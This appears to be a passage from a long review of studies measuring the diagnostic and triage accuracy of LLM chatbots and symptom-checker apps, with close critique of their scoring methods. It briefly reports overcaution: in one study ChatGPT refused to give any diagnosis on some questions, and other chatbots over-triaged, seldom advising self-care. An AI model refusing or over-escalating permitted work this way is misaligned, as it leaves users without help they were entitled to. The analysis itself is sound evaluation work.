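*The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same vignettes. The models matched the doctors on both diagnosis and urgency. They listed the right diagnosis among their first three in 142 of 144 replies (98.6%) and judged the urgency correctly in 133 (92.4%).

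They put the right diagnosis first in 125 replies (86.8%), compared with 65% for GPT-3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 46 cases, GPT-4o in 45 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in only 34. Gemini included the right diagnosis in its list of three in 47 cases, but ranked it second or third in 13 of them.

Some of the improvement since GPT-3 may come from better prompts. Sorich and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, reflect on their reasoning and then choose three diagnoses. When asking about urgency, they gave each model its own diagnoses along with the vignette. GPT-3 had received only a solved example.

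They also had the three models work together. Each model received the others' analyses and could revise its own, and a fourth model, Llama 3.1, identified the majority answer. The group put the right diagnosis first in 47 cases, one more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and got the urgency right in 44, one fewer than Claude. These one-case differences are no evidence that combining the models works better than using the best one alone.

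In March 2025, researchers tested eight chatbots, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on the same vignettes and asked for a single diagnosis for each. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that offers AI consulting, average accuracy was 89.8% for diagnosis and 76.8% for urgency. These figures rose to 91.7% and 86.2% when the prompt included the other 47 vignettes with their answers, which ordinary users couldn't supply. The examples probably helped more with urgency because they showed which cases were classed as "within a day" and which as "within a week".

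The examples made both over-triage and under-triage rarer. Without examples, 76.8% of replies had the right urgency and 89.1% were at least as urgent as the reference answer, so 12.2% were over-triage and 10.9% under-triage. With examples, the same calculation gives 8.3% and 5.5%. OwnYourAI also reports that the examples made the chatbots more cautious, with over-triage up from 53% to 66%. Those percentages are shares of the errors, and over-triage's share rose only because under-triage fell faster.

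According to the summary, the best chatbots, at 93.75%, come close to the doctors' 96%, but the chatbots had one attempt at the diagnosis and the doctors had three. The doctors' 96% is comparable with the 98.6% that Sorich and colleagues found, and nobody has published a top-1 score for the doctors alongside these chatbot results. The urgency comparison is also uneven because the doctors' 91% comes from the two merged levels, while the eight chatbots chose among four.

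### A score adjusted for difficulty

The eight-chatbot study also reported a capability comparison score, which is meant to give credit for solving hard cases. *symptomcheckR*, a free software package that calculates it, defines it in terms of d, the share of the tested systems that solved a given case. An easy case therefore has a high d. A system gains 1 − d for each case it solves and loses d for each case it misses. The score is

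50 × (1 + total points / number of cases).

The formula printed in the package's article codes a correct answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1, which would reward mistakes. This looks like a misprint, so the example below uses 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In the example, three invented chatbots answer four cases.

| Case | d | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Solved, 0 | Solved, 0 | Solved, 0 |
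| 2 | 0.67 | Solved, +0.33 | Missed, −0.67 | Solved, +0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | Solved, +0.33 | Solved, +0.33 | Missed, −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | Missed, −0.33 | Solved, +0.67 | Missed, −0.33 |
| Total points | | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| Score | | 54.2 | 54.2 | 41.7 |

Chatbot B is the only one to solve the hardest case, yet it scores the same as chatbot A. Solving a case gains 1 − d and missing it loses d, so the difference between the two is always exactly one point, however hard the case is. The whole formula therefore reduces to

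50 + 50 × (accuracy − average d of the cases answered).

If every system answers every case, the average d is the same for all of them, so the score must rank them exactly as plain accuracy does. The scores in the eight-chatbot study therefore had to preserve the rankings, as OwnYourAI notes they did.

The score is more useful for older apps, which often cannot process a case. In the 2020 test of 22 apps, 194 of 990 evaluations produced no recommendation. Suppose one app gets 90% right on cases that an average of 90% of apps solve, and another gets 60% right on cases that an average of only 50% solve. The first app scores 50 and the second 55, which compares them more fairly than their raw accuracy does.

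### Two companies and the same 400 vignettes

In Hammoud's study, three family doctors answered the 400 vignettes without looking anything up. They put the right diagnosis first in 49.7%, 61.3% and 72.5% of cases. Avey, an app made by the company where Hammoud works, scored 67.5%, above the doctors' average of 61.2% but below the best doctor's score. There were only three doctors and their scores differed by up to 23 points, so another three would probably have had quite a different average.

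Avey's lead over the doctors grows when more of the listed diagnoses are counted. Its first five included the right diagnosis in 90.0% of cases, compared with 72.9% for the doctors. But the doctors' figure for the first three was already 72.5%, which suggests that they rarely listed more than three diagnoses, so the top-5 comparison partly measures the length of the lists.

Hammoud reports the gaps between apps as relative differences, which look larger than differences in percentage points. Avey beat Ada, the next best app, "by 24.5%", but Ada scored 54.2%, so the gap was 13 points. Avey's reported lead over Babylon was 2,968%, but Babylon produced no list of diagnoses for 351 of the 400 vignettes, and each counted as a failure. K Health could not start 53 cases because it did not accept children or did not recognise the main complaint. Without those cases, its top-1 accuracy rises from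 about 28% to 32%.

Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra (2024), in *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested their employer's health chatbot, August, on the same vignettes. August had to get the details of each case by questioning a simulated patient, a language model that was given the vignette and told to answer only what August asked. After an average of 16 questions, August put the right diagnosis first in 327 of 400 cases (81.8%). Its first diagnosis was right for 87.4% of the common conditions and 74.7% of the less common ones. Counting its second suggestion raised the total only to 85.0%.

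The company compared this score with those of Hammoud's three doctors and concluded that August outperformed them. Its matching rule was in some ways stricter than Hammoud's, so the rule does not explain the lead. Hammoud had accepted an umbrella term for the reference diagnosis, but Bhatt and colleagues rejected "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" when the answer was chronic bronchitis. They accepted a more specific diagnosis or a direct cause, such as gonorrhoea for an inflamed urethra. Nobody rescored the doctors' answers under the new rule.

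Other features of the test could favour August. Its underlying model may have been trained on the published vignettes and answers. Doctors judged the replies, but the paper does not describe them as independent of the company or report how often they agreed. In both 400-vignette studies, the top-scoring product belonged to the authors' own company. The ranking may be right, but an independent team would have to repeat the comparison with new cases and new doctors before anyone could rely on it. Hammoud's results are public, but Bhatt and colleagues offer their data only on request.

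### Urgency advice from apps, chatbots and laypeople

Kopka and colleagues' review of 19 triage studies reports accuracies of 11.5% to 90.0% for apps, 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The apps vary so much that their average is a poor estimate of any one app's accuracy. The range for laypeople looks narrow partly because each figure averages a whole group, whereas some app figures are for single apps.

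The figures also overstate chatbots' lead over laypeople. The review reports 70.0% accuracy for GPT-3 on the 48 vignettes, which is consistent with scoring that merges two levels. Under that scoring, laypeople got 74.1% on the same cases, slightly more than GPT-3, but the review's highest figure for laypeople is 62.4%. The review therefore appears to have scored GPT-3 more leniently than laypeople.

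Averages by level of urgency show where each group fails:

| Average accuracy | Apps | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent (one study for language models and one for laypeople) | 53.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Doctor needed, not an emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models sent almost everyone to a doctor, which was right for the large middle group but wrong for nine out of ten of those who could have stayed at home. On the Reddit cases, Kopka and colleagues found that the advice of five chatbots was at least as urgent as necessary in 95.6% of replies, but the chatbots correctly advised self-care in only 6% of the self-care cases. These results are for GPT-4 and other models from the same period or earlier. The chatbots that Sorich and colleagues tested did much better, but they were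 scored on merged urgency levels, so a reply could confuse self-care with a visit to the doctor within a week and still count as correct.

Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between laypeople and apps in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021). They recruited 91 US adults online, none with medical training, and asked them to judge the urgency of the 45 cases from Semigran's 2015 study, rewritten without technical terms. Anyone who matched the apps' average earned a three-dollar bonus. The participants were right in 60.9% of cases, while the 15 apps from the 2015 study averaged 58.0%. Most participants did better than ten of the 15 apps.

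The apps and the laypeople had similar totals but made different mistakes. The apps recognised 80.6% of emergencies, compared with 67.5% for the laypeople, but they also sent 24.7% of self-care cases to emergency care, compared with 4.1% for the laypeople. Within each level of urgency, the cases that were hard for apps had little or no relation to those that were hard for people. An app could therefore correct some of its user's mistakes, provided the user can tell when the app is wrong.

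### How old the tested models are

None of the diagnosis results in the opening table is for a model released in 2026. The series of 48 vignettes ends with chatbots available in March 2025. The newest models in the table are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025 and tested on eye emergencies in *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study published in April 2026 tested 21 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0, which came out in late 2025. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models in that study had high accuracy on the final diagnosis.

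As of December 2026, the most recent of these diagnosis scores are for models about a year old, and most are for models at least two years old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations. The closest results for 2026 models come from the triage tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which included GPT-5.3 Instant. Sorich and colleagues warned in 2024 that a peer-reviewed result may be out of date by the time it is published.

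Newer models are unlikely to do worse at naming a diagnosis from a complete case, so older scores can serve as a rough minimum for the best current chatbots. This reasoning is weaker for judging how urgent a case is, because a new version may be more or less cautious than the last.

### When a set becomes too easy

Repeating the 48-vignette test with the latest models would do little to show which is best. Once nearly every system solves nearly every case, scores cluster just below 100%, a ceiling effect that hides differences in ability.

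By McNemar's test, a lead of six cases is significant if the weaker chatbot solves none that the stronger one misses. Under the same condition, a lead of five gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A chatbot that misses five cases or fewer therefore cannot be significantly worse than even a perfect one. On 48 vignettes, this ceiling begins at a score of 43, or about 90%.

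In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored above this line for the first diagnosis, the first three diagnoses and urgency. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above it for the first three diagnoses and urgency, but not for the first diagnosis. It got the first diagnosis right in 34 cases, which is significantly fewer than Claude's 46 no matter how much the two chatbots' errors overlap (p ≤ 0.004). A stricter scoring rule can therefore make a set of cases useful again for a while.

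In a very small set of cases, even a perfect score may not be significantly better than a much lower one. In the study by Gjunkshi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 solved all ten exam cases and Llama 4 put the right diagnosis first in six, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With 400 vignettes, a perfect score is significantly better than any score below 395 (98.75%), and August and Avey both scored well below that.

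The reference answers can also set a ceiling below 100%, above which a higher score may not mean better judgement. On the 48 vignettes, the doctors' answers matched the reference urgency 91% of the time. Some of the other 9% were surely mistakes, but some may reflect reasonable disagreement. The chatbots in Sorich and colleagues' study scored 92%. If a later model scores 98%, it may have better judgement, or it may simply agree more with the two doctors who wrote the answers.

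The ceiling also weakens the claim that chatbots match doctors. When both score about 97%, the cases are too easy to show which would do better on harder ones. The set is still useful as a safety check. If a new version of a chatbot gets 40 cases right when the previous version got 47, its maker should find out what went wrong before releasing it.

### From complete cases to real patients

A high score on complete cases is good evidence that a chatbot can recognise common and serious illnesses from a clear, accurate description. A chatbot that failed such cases would be unsuitable as a symptom checker. But the score does not measure how often people typing in symptoms at home will get the right answer.

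For *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023), Fraser, Crossland and colleagues gave ChatGPT the answers that patients waiting in a US emergency department had entered into the Ada app. They compared its suggestions with the diagnoses the patients received in the department. In the 30 cases with enough information, ChatGPT with GPT-4 put a correct diagnosis first in 33% and among its first three in 50%. Three emergency doctors who saw only the same answers averaged 47% and 69%.

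The doctors' low scores show that much of the drop from the vignette results came from relying on the patients' answers alone, which often did not point to a single illness. The doctor who made the final diagnosis had also examined the patient and probably ordered tests. GPT-4 scored lower than the doctors here, but with 30 cases the difference could be due to chance.

Urgency is the greater concern, because patients must decide how soon to seek care before anyone examines them. In the 37 cases with enough information for triage, GPT-4 agreed with at least two of the three doctors in 76%, but gave unsafe advice in eight (22%). The older GPT-3.5 gave unsafe advice in 15 (41%) and Ada in five (14%), although Ada's diagnoses were no better than ChatGPT's.

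These chatbots are now old. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), a much larger study, compared seven newer models with doctors' decisions on 39,375 patients at a university hospital. None agreed with the doctors closely enough to carry out triage unsupervised. The models did better with children and with problems in a clearly defined part of the body than with judging severity.

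## Measuring the breadth of the differential diagnosis

Most of the scores described so far depend only on the correct diagnosis. The rest of the list matters too, because patients and doctors have to act on it before anyone knows which diagnosis is correct. If a chatbot does not mention ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy growing outside the womb) to a woman with belly pain, she may not take a pregnancy test, and the first clear sign may be internal bleeding.

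A longer list is not always safer, because each extra condition can lead to a test, a delay or worry. Marc Succi, whose team ran the study of 21 models described below, said in an interview for Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that a stroke patient might wait an extra hour because the list included conditions that did not belong on it.

### One case, nine scores

In an invented case, a 28-year-old woman has had pain in her lower right belly since yesterday. She feels sick, and her period is a week late. Three doctors who read this description agree on six possible causes: appendicitis, ectopic pregnancy, a twisted ovary, a burst ovarian cyst, a kidney stone and a pelvic infection. They mark the first three as must-not-miss conditions, which are so dangerous that a doctor has to rule them out even when unlikely. An operation later shows that she has appendicitis.

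Neither chatbot gives reasons for the causes it lists. Chatbot A lists appendicitis, a burst ovarian cyst, a kidney stone, irritable bowel syndrome and constipation. Chatbot B lists the same five causes, the three that A left out, and four far-fetched ones: gallstones, a stomach ulcer, shingles and bowel cancer.

Coverage, which many papers call "recall", is the share of the six causes on the doctors' list that a reply includes. Precision is the share of the reply's suggestions that are on that list. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision). A must-not-miss score is coverage of the dangerous conditions alone. All-or-nothing scoring counts a reply as correct only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one.

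With a graded rubric, an adjudicator instead chooses the mark whose written description fits the whole reply. The table uses three such rubrics. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, doctors used the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5 and gives a 5 to any list that contains the exact final diagnosis. *ClinDEF* (2025) awards up to ten points for a differential but none if the reply omits the most dangerous explanation for the symptoms. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes five levels, from a list that misses a dangerous condition to one that is well ordered, well argued and of suitable breadth.

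| Measure | Chatbot A (5 diagnoses) | Chatbot B (12 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Precision | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| F1 | 55% | 67% |
| Must-not-miss conditions | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| All-or-nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Bond score (0 to 5) | 5 | 5 |
| *ClinDEF* (0 to 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Jiang and colleagues (1 to 5) | 1 | 3 |

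For the same five diagnoses, Chatbot A gets full marks on the Bond score because it found the appendicitis, but zero on *ClinDEF* because it ignored the late period. Both chatbots fail under all-or-nothing scoring, which hides the fact that A left out ectopic pregnancy while B only added harmless extras such as shingles.

A chatbot can raise its coverage and its must-not-miss score by listing more diagnoses, and it can raise its precision by naming only one likely diagnosis. A study therefore needs to report at least coverage, precision and the average list length.

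Jiang and colleagues also want adjudicators to judge a list only on the information the chatbot had at the time. A sensible list should not lose marks for failing to rank the eventual diagnosis first. Their rubric still needs a key for each case that names the acceptable alternatives and the dangerous conditions, and nobody has tested whether two adjudicators would give the same marks.

### Twenty-one models and 29 cases

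The best-known figure on breadth comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* by Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026). In 2025, they tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. These ranged from older models such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The 29 cases are teaching modules from the professional edition of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each begins with the patient's history, symptoms and examination, and later adds test results. Each stage has select-all-that-apply questions. The reader first selects the conditions that could explain the symptoms, then the tests to order, then the final diagnosis and the treatment. A fifth group of questions covers general medical knowledge related to the case. The models received each new stage together with the whole conversation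 so far, and moved on even if they had failed the previous one.

The researchers gave every case to every model three times and collected 16,254 replies, which works out to 258 questions, or about nine per case. The models answered in free text, and one of nine medical students matched each reply to the options in the answer key. Different students usually scored the three runs, but each reply had only one scorer, so the study cannot show how often two scorers would have disagreed about the same reply.

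The study tested the models with web search and optional reasoning settings turned off, so the results are a baseline rather than the best the models could do. The cases are public, so some models' training data may have included the answers. No doctors answered the questions, and Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study to compare models with people.

The models' average accuracy across all questions ranged from 81% to 90%. The researchers also report a failure rate, the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. It was lowest for the final diagnosis and highest for the differential, where it often exceeded 80%. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mass General Brigham, makes the slightly stronger claim that all 21 models failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80%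 of the time.

### How 80% failure fits with 81% to 90% accuracy

Accuracy here gives partial credit for each option judged correctly, while the failure rate counts any answer that is not fully correct as a failure. According to the health website Peter Attia MD, the models' accuracy on differential questions was about 75%.

As an illustration, suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all six right is

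0.75⁶ = 0.18.

The model scores 75% with partial credit but 18% with all-or-nothing scoring. The next table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Options judged correctly | Fully correct, 6 options | Fully correct, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |

A stage whose questions have more options therefore produces more failures, even if the model's judgement is equally good at every stage. The real questions vary in their number of options, and errors are unlikely to be independent. If a model got every option right in 75% of cases and every option wrong in the rest, its failure rate would be only 25%. A failure rate above 80% alongside an accuracy of about 75% suggests that the models got one or two options wrong on most questions, rather than getting a few questions completely wrong.

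The press release contrasts an 80% failure rate on the differential with a final diagnosis that was right "more than 90% of the time", and Medical Economics repeats the contrast. These two figures seem to come from different scoring rules. Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on the final diagnosis and on treatment at about 85% to 95% with partial credit, and the failure rate for the final diagnosis at just under 40% at worst. Under the same rule, accuracy is roughly 75% on the differential and 90% on the final diagnosis with partial credit, or under 20% and at least 60% without it. The differential is the weaker stage either way, but the gap is smaller than the 80% and 90% figures imply.

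The failure rate also does not show how harmful the errors were. A model would fail the question whether it left out a heart attack or added heartburn to an otherwise correct list.

### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues also combined each model's accuracy on the five kinds of question into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They drew five equally spaced axes from a central point, marked the model's accuracy on each kind of question along one axis, and joined the marks into a pentagon. The score is the pentagon's area divided by the area for a model with 100% on every axis. It is meant to reward balance, because in an average, high accuracy on some kinds of question can mask low accuracy on another.

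The area is easy to derive. Two neighbouring axes with accuracies a and b meet at 72 degrees, a fifth of a full turn, and the triangle between them has the area ½ab × sin 72°. A perfect model has five triangles with the area ½ × sin 72°. The constants cancel, which leaves

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

If a model has the same accuracy x on every axis, each product is x², and so is the score. Squaring 81% gives 66%, and squaring 90% gives 81%, so a nine-point gap between two models becomes 15 points. The published scores run from 64% to 78%, a gap of 14 points. Squaring alone would produce most of this wider spread, which Rao and colleagues present as evidence that the new score shows differences that are hard to see in accuracy. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

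The order of the axes affects the score, although it has no medical meaning. A model that scores 100% on three kinds of question and 50% on two gets (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5) / 5 = 65% if the two weak axes are adjacent, but (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 60% if a strong axis separates them. A perfectly balanced model with the same average, 80% on every axis, gets 64%, so the unbalanced model can score higher. In the paper's order, the two weakest axes, the differential and the choice of tests, are adjacent, which is the more favourable arrangement.

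The formula also confirms that the accuracies include partial credit. A model that got 20% on the differential and 100% on everything else would score (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 68%. Grok 4 scored 78%, so its accuracy on the differential must have been well above the 20% or less that its failure rate implies.

The paper is inconsistent about which model scored lowest. In the abstract it is Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 64%, but in the results section it is Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models optimised for reasoning averaged 76%, compared with 67% for the others. Many of the reasoning models were also newer, so general progress may partly explain the difference.

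### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Some of the same researchers had already used the MSD Manual cases in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023). They gave 36 cases to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, three times each. Two people scored every reply by entering it into the manual's modules, and ChatGPT earned a point for each correct decision. It scored 60.3% on the differential diagnosis, 76.9% on the final diagnosis and about 72% overall.

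Succi told Medical Economics that performance on the differential had not improved much in the three years between the studies. He may have been comparing ChatGPT's 60% accuracy in the earlier study with the failure rate above 80% in the later one. When both studies are scored with partial credit, accuracy on the differential rose from about 60% to about 75%, and the later figure includes several models that were already old.

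Although the models improved on both the differential and the final diagnosis, the differential has stayed weak relative to other questions. Both papers use regressions to compare question types. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 15.8 points lower on the differential than on general knowledge, and the 2026 coefficients imply a gap of 16 points. The gap between the differential and the final diagnosis was about 15 points in 2023 and 21 in 2026.

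The earlier paper also reports that ChatGPT sometimes recommended unnecessary tests and, on several questions about the differential or final diagnosis, refused to give any diagnosis. A low score on the differential can therefore result from excessive recommendations or a refusal to answer, as well as from a list that is too short.

### Lists scored against a reference set

Other studies have measured coverage and precision directly. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used models to list diagnoses from emergency department records up to the moment of each patient's admission to hospital. The main reference answers were the hospital's recorded diagnoses for the emergency visit, provided that a language model found direct evidence for them in the record. One clinician did the same task for 1,000 patients.

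| | Diagnoses per patient | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.8 | 83% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, shown five examples | 2.8 | 68% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4 | 77% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5, shown five examples | 2.2 | 59% | 30% |
| Clinician | 2.6 | 68% | 20% |

Both models listed more conditions than the clinician and covered more of the reference list. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt halved the length of Claude's lists, so the breadth of a differential depends heavily on the instructions.

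Without extra training on such records, no model reproduced the exact reference list for more than 4% of patients. Claude covered 83% of the diagnoses but would have failed on at least 96% of patients under an all-or-nothing rule, mainly because it listed too many diagnoses.

The low precision is partly due to the reference list, which had about 1.4 diagnoses per patient and came from billing records. Those records omit conditions that doctors rightly considered and then ruled out. A model that suggested a blood clot in the lung, as a careful doctor would, lost precision if the scan was clear, and so did the clinician.

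Li and colleagues also looked at six conditions that need quick treatment, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke. The clinician named 78% of the recorded cases, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were right. Claude named 85%, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. In a sample of 200 patients, it gave warnings for 46, while the records showed such a condition in 14. Some of the models' results come from small samples, so these comparisons are approximate. Used at home, Claude would catch slightly more emergencies than the clinician but lead to many more needless trips to hospital.

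The *Superhuman performance* study measured how many must-not-miss conditions were included in the differentials for 18 teaching cases, using only what a doctor would know when the patient arrived. OpenAI's o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors. On the same set of cases, o1-preview got a perfect score on R-IDEA, a ten-point rubric for documenting clinical reasoning, in 78 of 80 replies, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. The model was thus clearly better than senior doctors at explaining a differential but not clearly better at naming the dangerous conditions, though 18 cases could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference.

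### Near misses, strict wording and high marks

Coverage and precision both depend on what counts as a match. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* measured the strict overlap of terms between the chatbots' differentials and a textbook's. The overlap averaged 7% for ChatGPT, 36% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek. ChatGPT had done well on the first diagnosis, for which the study accepted trivial differences in wording, so its low overlap may reflect short lists and different vocabulary more than poor diagnostic ability.

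*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for near misses. It converts every diagnosis into an ICD-10 code and adds the broader groups above it, up to the chapter. For example, influenza becomes four entries: the specific code, its category, the section on influenza and pneumonia, and the chapter on the respiratory system. If the reference diagnosis is influenza and the reply is a viral cold, only the chapter matches, so coverage and precision are both one in four. If the reply is migraine, nothing matches and both are zero.

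Lim and colleagues tested 22 models on 730 computer-generated cases and asked for five diagnoses each time. MediPhi, a small model trained on medical text, ranked 20th for including the right diagnosis among its five but second on the new score. They conclude that the usual measure undervalues specialised models. However, second and thirteenth place on the new score were only 2.4 points apart, so small differences could reorder much of the table. The new score also bases partial credit on how diseases are classified, so a reply that names the wrong lung disease gains credit even if the disease it missed could be fatal.

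Graded marks can also hit a ceiling. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, scorers rated how comprehensive each differential was for 154 emergency patients. All five models had a median of 5, the highest mark, while the comparison doctors had a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3 got a 5 for 86% of patients, compared with 41% for the doctors. A mark for comprehensiveness favours long lists, so it needs to be reported with a measure of precision.

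*ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why scores for different stages are hard to compare. It scored the differential on a graded scale out of 100 and the final diagnosis by F1. On the English cases, GPT-5-mini scored 62 for the differential and 58% for the final diagnosis, while GPT-4o-mini scored 59 and 93%. Because the scoring methods differ, these gaps are weak evidence that GPT-5-mini is better at the differential or that GPT-4o-mini is better at the final diagnosis.

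Users can also ask a chatbot what else might be wrong. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) describes a way to test this using 302 NEJM cases with differentials written by doctors. The model makes several attempts, each listing up to seven diagnoses, and a fixed medical vocabulary is used to distinguish different conditions from synonyms. Coverage rises only when a further attempt adds a condition on the doctors' list that earlier attempts missed.

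### Do chatbots settle too early?

Rao and colleagues attribute their results to a flaw in how the models reason. They argue that doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down, whereas models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer, an error doctors call premature closure.

There is a good case for this view. The models did well on the final diagnosis of the same patients, so they evidently had the necessary information about the diseases. They were weakest at the one stage that requires several answers at once, and this was true of old and new models and of every company's products. A plausible cause is that benchmarks that accept only one final answer reward a model for reaching it but not for retaining alternatives.

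In other experiments, models have settled on a diagnosis too soon. In one example from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the model Kimi K2 Thinking could request test results before answering but requested none. It diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without offering a differential, although a routine blood count would have pointed to acute leukaemia.

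Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured how often language models choose a diagnosis before they have enough evidence. They split 1,050 published cases into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three language models had marked the point at which the evidence was first sufficient to exclude the other nine diagnoses. The nine open-weight models tested answered before that point in 25% to 99% of cases. Making them wait until then raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points in the cases where they had answered early. Models that were still waiting when the evidence became sufficient gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem.

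These results show that premature closure occurs, but not that it caused the failures on the MSD Manual cases. All-or-nothing scoring cannot distinguish a list that is too short from one that is too long, and the published results do not show how many options the models chose. Partial credit can also give both errors the same score. If three of six options are correct and a model chooses only one of them, it has judged four of the six correctly, or 67%. A model that chooses all three and adds two wrong ones gets the same score.

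The differential stage also comes before any test results, and the model may have more options to judge. Doctors would probably find that stage harder too, but nobody measured by how much. In the *Superhuman performance* study, two doctors and OpenAI's o1 gave differentials for 79 real emergency patients at three points. All of them improved as information came in, and o1's lead was largest at the start. On arrival, its list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one for 66% of patients, compared with 54% for the better doctor. By admission, the figures were 80% and 76%. These figures measure whether the list contained the answer, not how broad it was, but they do not fit the idea that models do worst relative to doctors when information is scarce.

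*EarlyDx* did count the diagnoses, and the leading models listed more than the clinician. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the models settled early on a diagnosis, at least when the prompt asks for a list.

The two kinds of experiment probably measure different behaviour. Feng and colleagues tested when a model stops gathering evidence, while the MSD Manual questions tested which conditions it accepts at a fixed point. Reasoning seems to affect the two differently. When Feng and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in seven of their models, the share of cases answered early rose to between 94% and 99.7%, and accuracy fell in six of the seven. Rao and colleagues found that models built for reasoning did better, although they tested them with the optional settings off.

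Definitions of premature closure also vary. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) count any specific answer as premature closure if the model should have asked for more information, sent the patient to a doctor or declined. Five models did this in 73% to 96% of replies to health questions that lacked important details but did not sound urgent, and in 5% to 36% of replies when the questions did sound urgent. In one example, Grok 3 gave someone with trembling hands a detailed differential and interim advice. By this definition, a chatbot can close prematurely even if it lists many possible diagnoses. For people who type one line about their symptoms, this may be a more common problem than a list that is too short.

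A study can test whether a model settles on a diagnosis early by recording its differential repeatedly as information arrives. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) does this for scans of the brain and nervous system. The model starts with only the patient's history, requests one scan at a time, and after each request gives four diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 100%. The score is the total probability given to the right diagnosis and acceptable alternatives, minus the total given to the other diagnoses. A model that gives 60% to the right diagnosis, 20% to an acceptable alternative and 20% to unrelated conditions scores 0.6.

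A lucky guess at the start would score well on this measure alone. *DDx-TRACE* therefore also compares the turn at which the model first puts a correct diagnosis at the top of its list with the turn at which it has also received every scan that doctors consider essential. A model that stops between those two turns has stopped too early, even though its answer is right. For select-all-that-apply questions like those in the MSD Manual, a simpler improvement would be to publish how many correct options each model left out and how many wrong ones it added, and to give the same questions to doctors.

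## Testing cases with missing information

A vignette usually contains every fact needed for the answer, but someone at home may type one line and leave out the most important detail. Researchers imitate this by withholding information from the chatbot, and the case of the woman with pain in her lower right belly illustrates three ways to do it. They can remove one kind of information, such as her gynaecological history, including her late period. They can reveal the case in stages, starting with her symptoms and ending with the scan, as in the study of 21 models. Or they can give only her age, sex and main complaint and let the chatbot ask for the rest.

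Removing information from a case shows how much the chatbot's answer depended on it. Presenting the case in stages shows when the chatbot settles on a diagnosis and whether it later revises it. Only a test that lets the chatbot ask questions can show whether it finds out what it needs, and the prompt used to test ChatGPT Health forbade questions.

### Removing one kind of information

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen et al., 2026) used 469 cases from NEJM picture quizzes and two sets of medical exam questions. A language model sorted the facts of each case into six categories, and the researchers hid one category at a time. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then had to name the diagnosis without asking any questions.

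| Information removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
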